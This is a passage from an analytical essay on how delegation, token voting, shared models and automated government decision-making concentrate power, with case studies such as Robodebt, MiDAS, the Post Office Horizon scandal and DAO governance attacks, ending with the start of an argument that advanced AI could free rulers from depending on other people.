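Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, proved a general version of this. They assumed that people delegate only to someone better informed, and considered "local" mechanisms, in which each person's choice depends only on the people near them in a social network. No local mechanism can guarantee both that delegation sometimes makes the group more likely to be right than direct voting does, and that it never makes a large group noticeably less likely to be right. They also designed a non-local mechanism that guarantees both. It limits how many votes one delegate can collect, so someone central has to monitor and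 control the delegations, and that person would also need oversight.

Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) reply in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* that the result depends on the social network. In their model, anyone can delegate to anyone, since people may have heard of experts they don't know. They prove that, for several patterns of delegation, the largest bloc of votes very probably becomes a negligible share of the total as the group grows. They also prove that delegation then satisfies probabilistic versions of both requirements.

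The group size required depends on how many people delegate. In one of the patterns, each voter delegates with probability p to a randomly chosen, more competent voter. The most competent voter's bloc then grows roughly as nᵖ, where n is the number of voters. Among 10,000 voters, that is about 100 votes if half delegate, but about 4,000 if nine in ten do. A bloc of 4,000 would dominate most ballots, so the theorem gives little assurance to an organisation of ordinary size whose members nearly all delegate.

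### How the German Pirate Party's delegates voted

The German Pirate Party ran the best-documented trial of liquid democracy, using a platform called LiquidFeedback to survey members' opinions and prepare its programme. One linguistics professor received so many delegations that his "vote was like a decree", according to *Der Spiegel* (quoted by Halpern and colleagues). *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed almost half a million votes cast on 6,517 proposals between August 2010 and November 2013. Only 38 people ever had more than 100 delegations, and delegations became more unequally distributed over time.

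When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the count, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. On average, powerful delegates reversed about one in three of the results they had enough votes to decide. These delegates supported proposals and sided with the majority more often than ordinary members did.

Kling and colleagues attribute this restraint to members' careful choice of delegates, public voting, and the risk of immediately losing delegations. They also found that as members gained experience, their own approval of proposals fell from about 80% to below 50%, but it stayed near 70% when the votes delegates cast for them were included. Since most proposals needed two thirds to pass, delegates may have saved the platform from deadlock, but they may also have passed proposals that experienced members would have rejected.

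The theoretical indices underestimated these delegates' power. The Banzhaf index assumes that voters are as likely to say no as yes, but approval in the party was usually close to the two-thirds threshold, where a large bloc can easily tip the result. Kling and colleagues warn that delegates who hold back now may not always do so. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) adds that good behaviour by delegates is no argument against spreading power more evenly. It proposes that members name several acceptable delegates, so that the system can choose among them to keep the largest bloc small.

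### Voting with tokens

Liquid democracy starts by giving each person one vote, whereas most blockchain organisations give one vote to each token, and people can buy tokens. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it automatically. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, the holders of governance tokens vote on changes to smart contracts and on how to spend a common treasury. According to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), the major DAOs hold more than 8 billion dollars in total.

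The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, doubted early on that decentralised systems could do without a centre. In *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021), it argued that code, like a contract, cannot cover every eventuality, so someone must decide what to do when the unexpected happens. The developers of many blockchains had also allocated a large part of the first coins to insiders.

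Code can't cover every situation, so somebody must govern a decentralised system, but that doesn't mean only a few people can. In a town meeting, for example, many people decide together how to handle the unexpected. The allocation of coins is better evidence than incomplete code that decentralisation is an illusion, because it determines who has the votes when something unexpected happens. BIS also saw an advantage for regulators, who can hold identifiable decision-makers responsible.

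*Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, examined who makes the decisions in four large protocols, using data from November 2022 and May 2023. In each protocol, the 100 largest holders had over 80% of the governance tokens, and this share changed little between the two dates. Some of those holders were exchanges that may have held tokens for thousands of customers, so the figure may overstate how much belongs to a few people. The most powerful voters were mostly delegates, and Born and colleagues could not identify about a third of them.

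*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, using blockchain data from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) followed five protocols up to June 2025. In four, the Gini coefficient of token holdings was above 0.99. Thirteen delegates together held more than half of the delegated votes in the lending protocol Compound, and sixteen did in the exchange Uniswap. In ENS, which assigns readable names to blockchain addresses, one delegate held half.

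Low turnout gives large token holders more control over votes. *Concave is the New Linear* reports that typically only about 5% of circulating tokens are used in a vote, so someone with slightly more than 2.5% of circulating tokens can outvote everyone else who votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each have more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together control 76.2% of the voting power.

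Turnout is low partly because of apathy, but also because many tokens are unregistered or held where their owners can't vote with them. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 36 require holders to register before they can vote, and on average only 21% of the tokens in holders' hands were registered. Many of the rest were on exchanges or in lending programs, which usually offer no way to vote. In 2022 the exchange Binance registered to vote in Uniswap with tokens it held, then withdrew after an outcry and called the registration a mistake. Holders had reason to worry, because in 2020 exchanges had voted with customers' deposits in the dispute that split the Steem network and produced Hive.

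Some DAOs tried to give long-term supporters more influence, and ended up concentrating power further. Curve, another exchange, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Most people don't want to wait that long to sell, so a company called Convex locks up tokens for them and gives them a substitute token they can sell at any time. Convex passes most of the profits on to them but keeps the votes. It had 53% of the voting power in Curve when Pahari and colleagues did their study.

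Votes also matter less if someone else carries out the decision. Many projects keep their funds or their power to change the software in a multi-signature wallet, where a transaction goes through only if enough holders of the wallet's secret keys approve it. Two DAOs in the study by Pahari and colleagues elect a council of seven every six months. After an election, voters depend on the outgoing members to remove themselves from the wallet and add their successors.

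One proposal for restraining large holders is to give each wallet votes equal to the square root of its tokens, as in some forms of quadratic voting. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one wallet would then have 100 votes. But if that person splits the tokens equally among 100 wallets, each wallet has 10 votes, which makes 1,000 in all. With one token in each of 10,000 wallets, the holder has 10,000 votes, as many as with one vote per token. *Concave is the New Linear* concludes that using wallets as false identities in this way defeats this kind of voting. Checking who owns each wallet would help, but it deters people from voting. Only two of the 48 DAOs do it, and in one of them, Goldfinch, just 0.43% of tokens were registered to vote.

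### Beanstalk and Compound

Token voting also lets an outsider take control by buying or borrowing votes. Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, had an emergency rule that allowed a proposal to be carried out after one day if it had two thirds of the votes. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to send the project's assets to himself. A day later he borrowed about a billion dollars through flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. He exchanged the money for more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loans within seconds, before any other voter could react. Beanstalk's users lost about 182 million dollars, of which he kept roughly 80 million.

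In July 2024 a group of investors won an ordinary vote in Compound. Token holders voted by 682,191 to 633,636 to put 499,000 tokens, worth about 24 million dollars, into a vault the group had designed. Compound has issued 10 million tokens, so votes from less than 7% of them were enough to pass the proposal. Critics called it an attack, while the group said it had followed the rules and would invest idle money. Unlike Beanstalk's emergency rule, Compound's rules require a delay between a vote and its execution. The two sides negotiated during the delay, and the group dropped the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

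Both proposals passed under the rules, so the number of token holders offered no protection. The delay did more to protect Compound's holders. Requiring voters to lock up their tokens also helps, because an attacker who has to keep them for weeks will share in the damage. Pahari and colleagues found no successful purchase of votes in any DAO that requires lock-ups. But long lock-ups also drove Curve's holders to Convex, so a DAO that uses them to defend itself against sudden buyers may end up with a permanent majority holder.

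### Whether revocable delegation is different

Defenders of delegation argue that its critics confuse delegates with owners. A delegate does not own the tokens and can lose the votes at any time. By the test of reversibility, a delegate with half the votes is less worrying than an owner with half the tokens, because nobody can dismiss the owner. The German Pirates' delegates may have held back from using their power partly because they risked losing votes, which would support this argument.

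The defence fails for Convex because it does not let customers exchange their substitute tokens for the originals. They have to trade on the open market instead, often at a large discount. The defence is also weaker when most of a delegate's votes come from one large investor, because small holders who withdraw their votes will hardly affect the delegate's power.

Few people seem to withdraw their delegated votes, even where they can do so freely. Messias and Ide counted 119,781 times that an ENS holder set or changed a delegate up to June 2025, and their network of delegations has 114,467 links. Since each link takes at least one such choice, most holders probably chose once and never changed delegate. They may be satisfied with their delegates, although Messias and Ide found that delegates' records often didn't match the priorities that token holders expressed in online forums. The website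 where many people choose delegates can also rank them by voting power, which helps those who already have the most votes.

Delegated voting power is therefore easier to take back than owned voting power, but mainly when delegators learn how their delegate voted. DAOs could send each delegator a summary of the delegate's votes, or end delegations after a year unless the holder renews them. Letting people divide their votes among several delegates may also reduce concentration. The 0x Protocol allows this, and it was the only DAO in the study by Pahari and colleagues where delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones.

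### Open models and concentrated computing power

AI developers face a similar question about openness. Some publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run, study or change the model without the developer's permission.

Publishing a model's weights does disperse some control. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model under a permissive licence. Within weeks the American company Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship, and published the result. DeepSeek could not stop this or take back the copies. Companies that rent access to a closed model are more exposed to its owner's decisions. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming tools,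 had to its Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive said Anthropic gave less than five days' notice.

But R1 has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, loading the model takes at least nine of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. DeepSeek also published smaller, less capable versions that run on a laptop. Training takes far more computing power. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model on which it built R1, equivalent to more than 300 years on a single chip.

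David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness by itself does little to reduce large companies' control of AI, because computing power, data and labour remain concentrated. They are largely right about who can build the next leading model. A developer can also stop publishing weights at any time, and most users could not train a replacement. But people who already have the weights can keep using the model on their own terms and move it between data centres. Nobody can recall the copies, which protects these users but also makes it impossible to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

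### Many agencies, one model

Separate institutions can also lose their independence by using the same model. Suppose three public agencies offer similar grants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of eligible applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject the same eligible person is 0.1³, or 0.1%, so about 100 out of 100,000 eligible people who apply to all three receive nothing. If the agencies use the same model and give it the same information, they all reject the same people, and 10,000 receive nothing. Each agency's error rate is still 10%, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would see no difference.

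Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured this effect in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, that ratio is 100. In their experiments, systems that shared training data failed the same people more consistently. Results for systems built on the same model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. A common supplier is therefore a reason to test for shared errors, but does not prove that they exist.

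Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that institutions may choose a shared system even when they would do better without it. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can rank candidates with its own recruiters or with a common algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, whereas a separate ranking by its own recruiters might catch a good candidate whom the first firm missed. Under some conditions, each firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever the other does, yet when both switch, their hires are worse on average than if both had kept their recruiters.

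A shared model has advantages too. If it wrongly rejects 5% of applicants where separate officials would wrongly reject 10%, it halves these mistakes, and one correction can fix an error at all three agencies. But the applicants it wrongly rejects have nowhere else to apply. Whoever maintains the model can also change all three agencies' decisions with one update, although the law gives each agency its own authority.

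Buying language models from different suppliers protects against shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of many models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. An agency that wants a second opinion on a rejected application may therefore learn more from a caseworker who interviews the applicant than from another company's model.

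## How automated decisions move authority away from officials and citizens

When a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with software, it keeps the same legal powers over applicants, but the people who design the software now decide how the office uses those powers.

### From the counter to the computer

Dutch officials who awarded student grants in the mid-twentieth century had a lot of freedom. They guessed the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he might decide that the student could afford to pay for a degree. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, trace what happened to this freedom as computers arrived. They start from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level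 bureaucrat, a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has enough discretion to make policy in practice.

From the mid-1960s the student grants office used computers to store records and print standard letters. The letters required standard categories of case, and these categories determined which facts officials needed to collect. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the whole assessment in detail, and staff then only typed in forms. A person looked at an application only if the student objected to the result. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Once students entered their own data, the typists began to disappear too, leaving a system-level bureaucracy made up mainly of designers, managers and help-desk staff.

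Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. After that, cameras recorded the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. A new law also ended reductions for missing signs. At first, the notices did not include the agency's telephone number.

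Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. The designers of the Dutch student grant system, for example, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Politicians had approved the budgets and the changes to the rules, but they never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of government.

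Automation creates pressure to centralise an agency and write its rules in if/then form, which makes further automation easier. It is also hard to reverse, because an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers has nobody to take the decisions back. Florida cut the staff of its children and families department by 43% after it automated public benefits, according to *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008).

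### Programmers as rule-makers

American law treats making a rule and applying it as separate acts. An agency that makes a rule usually has to publish a draft and take comments. When it decides one person's case, it has to give notice and a chance to be heard. Citron argues that a program combines both acts without either set of safeguards, because programmers routinely change a rule's substance when they turn it into code.

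Suppose a law stops payments to anyone who refuses a job "without good cause". If the programmer creates a field for whether a claimant refused a job but not for why, the system can't apply the exception. No legislator voted to remove it, and the programmer may not have noticed. In Colorado, a benefits system with many rules mistranslated into code made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions after its launch in 2004.

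Claimants can ask for a hearing, but Citron points out that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right. An expert could show when it is wrong, but American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its value, and this works badly for software. Hiring an expert for 50,000 dollars looks absurd when the disputed benefit is worth 2,000, but if the same fault affects 10,000 people, 20 million dollars is at stake.

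The need to automate rules can also influence which ones officials adopt. In Massachusetts, IT specialists talked officials out of benefit rules that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that automation undermines the expertise that justifies delegating power to agencies. By that reasoning, an agency that cannot explain its own software has a much weaker claim to that power.

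### A Robodebt debt, from statute to debt collector

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It searched for welfare overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

Take an invented student, Mia, who earned A$2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights. She then lost her job and spent the other 16 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing and saying so truthfully. By law, her benefit in each fortnight depended on her income in that fortnight, so she owed nothing. But the tax office knew only her income for the year, and Robodebt spread this evenly:

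(10 × 2,600 + 16 × 0) / 26 = 1,000

On this calculation, Mia earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 16 in which she had reported no income. Under simplified rules, in which the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$425. Over 16 fortnights, the program would calculate an overpayment of A$6,800, when the correct figure was zero.

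For any claimant, the averaged debt is

D = Σ [b(rᵢ) − b(ȳ)]

where the sum covers the fortnights on benefit, b is the benefit due at a given income, rᵢ is the income the person reported for fortnight i, and ȳ is the year's income divided by 26. A correct calculation would use the real income of each fortnight in place of ȳ. The two reliably agree only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that this assumption was unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Averaging could also understate a real debt, for instance if somebody had hidden two well-paid fortnights in a year on benefit.

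The following table traces Mia's debt through the system.

| Stage | What happens to Mia | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament ties her benefit to each fortnight's income | Parliament has it at the start |
| Interpretation in code | The designers substitute a yearly average | Designers and the managers who approve their work |
| Data matching | The program finds a gap between her tax record and her reports | Designers, who set the criteria for a review |
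| Default outcome | She cannot find her old payslips, so the average stands | The department, which no longer has to prove the debt |
| Notice | A letter tells her to explain the gap | The department, which chooses what to tell her |
| Enforcement | A debt collector contacts her | The department and its contractors |

The most damaging part of the scheme was its default, which shifted the burden of proof to recipients, as the Australian law journal LSJ explains. A person who had moved house and missed the letter, or whose old employer had gone out of business, could end up owing thousands of dollars without any official having found that they were overpaid. The department could reasonably have used an averaged figure as a reason to question Mia, but it treated the figure as correct unless she supplied a better one.

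By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about the number of reviews it had previously started in a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found in 2017 that the first letters had left out the scheme's helpline number.

### Five years of warnings

Some officials saw the problems before the scheme began. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that a director shared her reservations but felt under time pressure to push the proposal forward. That November, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised against averaging.

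The proposal went ahead despite the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Mark Withnell, a senior official, intentionally misled officers at Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the submission on which cabinet would base its decision. It also concludes that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, among other things by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of the department's reply to his first request.

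Meanwhile, recipients were challenging their debts at a tribunal, which ruled against averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped the person who brought the case, but the program kept averaging other recipients' income.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services advice that cast serious doubt on Australia's Robodebt scheme, but Social Services did not urgently pass it on to Human Services, which ran the program. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised Human Services that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested solely on income averaging. Lawyers Weekly reports that Human Services kept this advice secret from Social Services for six weeks. In November the government stopped raising such debts, and the Federal Court declared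 one of them unlawful.

### What the inquiry found, and what victims have received

A royal commission into Robodebt, led by former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal.

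Published figures for the scheme's size differ because some cover the debts raised and others the money collected. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It urged the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, to tell the public in plain language when software makes decisions, and to release the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also suggested a body with power to audit automated decisions. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis had already proposed that agencies' decision trees be published. The legal scholar Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after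 the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms since the commission protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and none by the other four. One of those four was Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made during its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

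The government refunded or cancelled the victims' debts, and in 2022 it distributed A$112 million from a 2021 court settlement. The victims' lawyers appealed in September 2024, seeking a better settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, had said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. According to The New Daily (2026), the total cost to the government exceeds A$2.4 billion, which is more than the scheme claimed in debts.

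People who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone who received a notice in 2015 could therefore wait 13 years. Those who did not register by May 2026 will get nothing from the new settlement.

### Separating the software from the law

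Nataliya Ilyushina said in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that "it is not the machine that failed", and blamed people who misjudged what it could do. Clerks applying Robodebt's rule by hand would have made the same mistake about Mia, and officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015. But clerks could not have sent 20,000 letters a week, and more people would probably have noticed that the sums made no sense. Management chose the unlawful rule and kept it in use, while automation made it easy to apply to hundreds of thousands of people.

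In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any human involvement. If information from an employer did not match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply, the system could automatically make a finding of fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made alone up to August 2015, and it reversed 93% of them.

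That figure covers only fully automated findings of fraud in the first review. It is often misquoted as the error rate of the whole system, but it leaves out ordinary decisions on claims and any fraud the system missed. A larger review put the error rate at 85% for about 40,000 automated findings and 44% for findings in which staff had played some part. Human involvement was associated with fewer errors, but a 44% error rate means the agency's problems went beyond its software. The punishment was severe because the legislature had set the penalty for fraud at four times the overpayment.

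Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. For years the tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing receipt or a small unpaid contribution. It read the law as requiring this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. That reading would have led to the same ruinous bills without any software. But software influenced who received them, because a risk model helped choose which applications officials examined, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

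At the British Post Office, by contrast, the software itself was faulty. Its Horizon accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, sometimes showed shortfalls in branch accounts when no money was missing. Horizon only reported the shortfalls. Post Office managers decided to demand that the people who ran the branches pay the difference, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, which a branch operator could hardly do without access to Fujitsu's records. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon between 1999 and 2015. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute.

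Better code would have prevented the false shortfalls at the Post Office, but it would not have helped the Dutch parents, whose bills resulted from how the authority interpreted the law. But all four institutions put the burden of proof on people who had little access to the evidence. This is the most useful warning sign for a new system, and an outsider can check for it without reading any code.

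### The case for automation

Human discretion also harms people. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared asylum decisions by American immigration judges. One judge in Miami granted 5% of the claims from Colombians, while another in the same building granted 88%. Individual claims differ, but differences between the judges' caseloads are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A program gives identical files the same answer on any day, and it cannot judge applicants on something an official happens to notice outside the file.

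Bovens and Zouridis cite a 2000 study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that decisions were of much higher legal quality when expert systems fully supported them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York arrests to predict which defendants would miss court if released. In their simulation, following its predictions could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without any increase in missed court dates or crime. In practice, judges might have ignored the predictions or had good reasons to depart from them, but a reduction of that size would spare thousands of people from jail.

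Speed also matters, because a poor family that waits three months for the right decision may lose its home. Software is also easier to test than an official. An auditor can submit the same application under a hundred names and compare the results, but only if the agency allows it and the system keeps records. Citron found that benefits systems in Colorado and Texas did not record the facts and rules behind each decision.

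The case for automation is strongest where the law consists of clear conditions and the data measure what those conditions specify. A speed camera measures the speed that the limit restricts. Robodebt had no record of the fortnightly income that the law required, so its consistency only meant that it repeated one mistake. Even speed cameras can cause injustice, as they would for the Dutch driver with the missing sign. Bovens and Zouridis call this a new form of arbitrariness, caused by excessive rigidity rather than an official's bias.

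### Power exercised through software

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that automation increases the amount of power as well as moving it from street-level officials to another group. He uses "automatic authorities" to mean systems that substantially determine what people may know, what they may have and what options they face. Much like Dahl, he considers how strongly power affects someone (its degree), how much of that person's life it covers (its scope) and how many people it reaches (its concentration).

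Automation can raise the degree of power without any change to the law. If inspectors catch one breach in twenty, a fine of A$1,000 costs a rule-breaker A$50 per breach on average. If an automated system catches every breach, each breach costs the full A$1,000. Automation also concentrates power, because one choice applies to everyone. Lazar gives the example of Northpointe, the company behind a program that predicts reoffending. Its chief executive, unlike any single judge, could influence thousands of bail decisions across the United States by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

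Concentration also makes errors quicker to correct, as when several agencies share a model. Australia's government stopped averaging welfare recipients' incomes within weeks of deciding to, but it had refused to make that decision for four years. Centralised software lets the people in charge correct errors easily, but it makes everyone else more dependent on their willingness to do so.

Lazar argues that good aims are not enough to justify such power. The right people must also hold it and use proper procedures. Recovering real overpayments was a defensible aim for Robodebt, but the procedure was unfair and officials had no legal authority to average incomes. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, put most weight on authority. They argue that automated systems now perform "acts of rule", often without legislative authorisation, and that representative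 institutions must authorise them. This requirement is reasonable and would have exposed Robodebt, but authorisation alone does not make a system just. The Dutch parents suffered under a reading of the law that the highest court had approved.

It is less clear whether software can hold power of its own. In Lazar's view, a program that follows fixed rules is a tool of whoever installed it, but a system that learns its behaviour, and works too fast and at too great a scale for anyone to control effectively, may be exercising power itself. Robodebt was plainly a tool. Generative AI, which produces text or other content from patterns it has learned, is harder to classify because its developers do not write the rules it follows.

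### Whether government AI decides or advises

*Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report, distinguishes software that makes a decision from software that recommends one or guides an official through the facts and the law. The best-documented uses of generative AI in government are advisory, and their number is growing. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 federal agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023.

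Britain's Home Office published an evaluation of two AI tools for asylum caseworkers in April 2025. One summarised interview transcripts and saved an average of 23 minutes per case. The other searched policy documents about applicants' home countries and saved 37 minutes. The evaluators removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Caseworkers still made every decision. But if a summary omits the night an applicant was arrested and the caseworker doesn't return to the transcript, part of the decision has in effect been automated.

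Older expert systems caused a similar problem. Groothuis and Svensson found that most errors arose where the software supported only part of a decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis suggest from this evidence that a half-automated office may be the worst of their three types. An agency could measure how much its tool influences decisions by giving some caseworkers the file without the tool's advice. If their decisions barely differ from those of caseworkers who see the advice, the tool has little power by Dahl's measure. If officials reverse their decisions whenever the advice changes, they are mostly approving decisions made by the tool.

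The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff a generative AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects. In December it added AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, for work that includes reviewing products before approval. Use is optional, and the agency describes the tools as support for its reviewers, who remain responsible for the decisions.

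Medicare, the American health programme for older people, is testing the use of AI and other technology to check whether certain treatments meet its coverage rules before it pays for them. Companies in six states have done these checks since January 2026. Medicare requires a qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse, but the companies supply both the clinicians and the software. Medicare pays them a share of the spending they avert, so they earn more when they refuse more often. It says it will adjust payments for the quality of their work, which should weaken that incentive but does not remove it.

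Official documents contain less about careless uses. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica published the code of a tool that a government efficiency team had used to choose contracts for cancellation at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool used a language model to judge whether the department could do without each contract, but gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of the text. The model sometimes overstated values by a factor of about a thousand, listing contracts worth 35,000 dollars as worth 34 million. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation. The department said that staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, so the tool's role was formally advisory, but it still determined which contracts needed a justification to continue.

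In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with the title of minister, and said it would gradually take over awarding public contracts to keep corruption out. The decree appointing his government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. If he carries out the plan, companies that lose a tender will have been turned down by a system the prime minister controls rather than by an ordinary official.

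## How advanced AI could remove rulers' dependence on other people

If Albania's prime minister wanted a public contract to go to a friend, a procurement official could refuse to sign, leak the file or work slowly. Software that awards contracts will do none of these things unless someone has built it to. Rulers have always needed people who could obstruct them in these ways, and advanced AI could end that need without any constitutional change.

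### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers to get anything done.
2. These people can refuse to cooperate.
3. AI could do most of their work.
4. Once AI does the work, a ruler loses little when people refuse.

Rulers have so far needed other people to carry out their decisions. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours notes, and an American president directs nearly 3 million employees. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, thinks the difficulty of getting orders carried out has limited presidents more than the Constitution has.

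Rulers also depend on people who never think of refusing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep economies and states roughly in line with their wishes. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without intending to, because economies and states need their labour and thought. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, so a government that wants revenue has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated.

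Oil provides a partial test of this reasoning, since a government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that rising oil income did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil states still need soldiers, police and clerks, so they test only the part of the argument about taxpayers.

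People may refuse orders less often than expected. Some South Korean soldiers held back in December 2024, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that depended entirely on people have still seized property and committed genocide. Dependence on others makes an atrocity harder to organise. A ruler would gain less from automation in a country where almost nobody dares to refuse.

### One order and 1,000 officials

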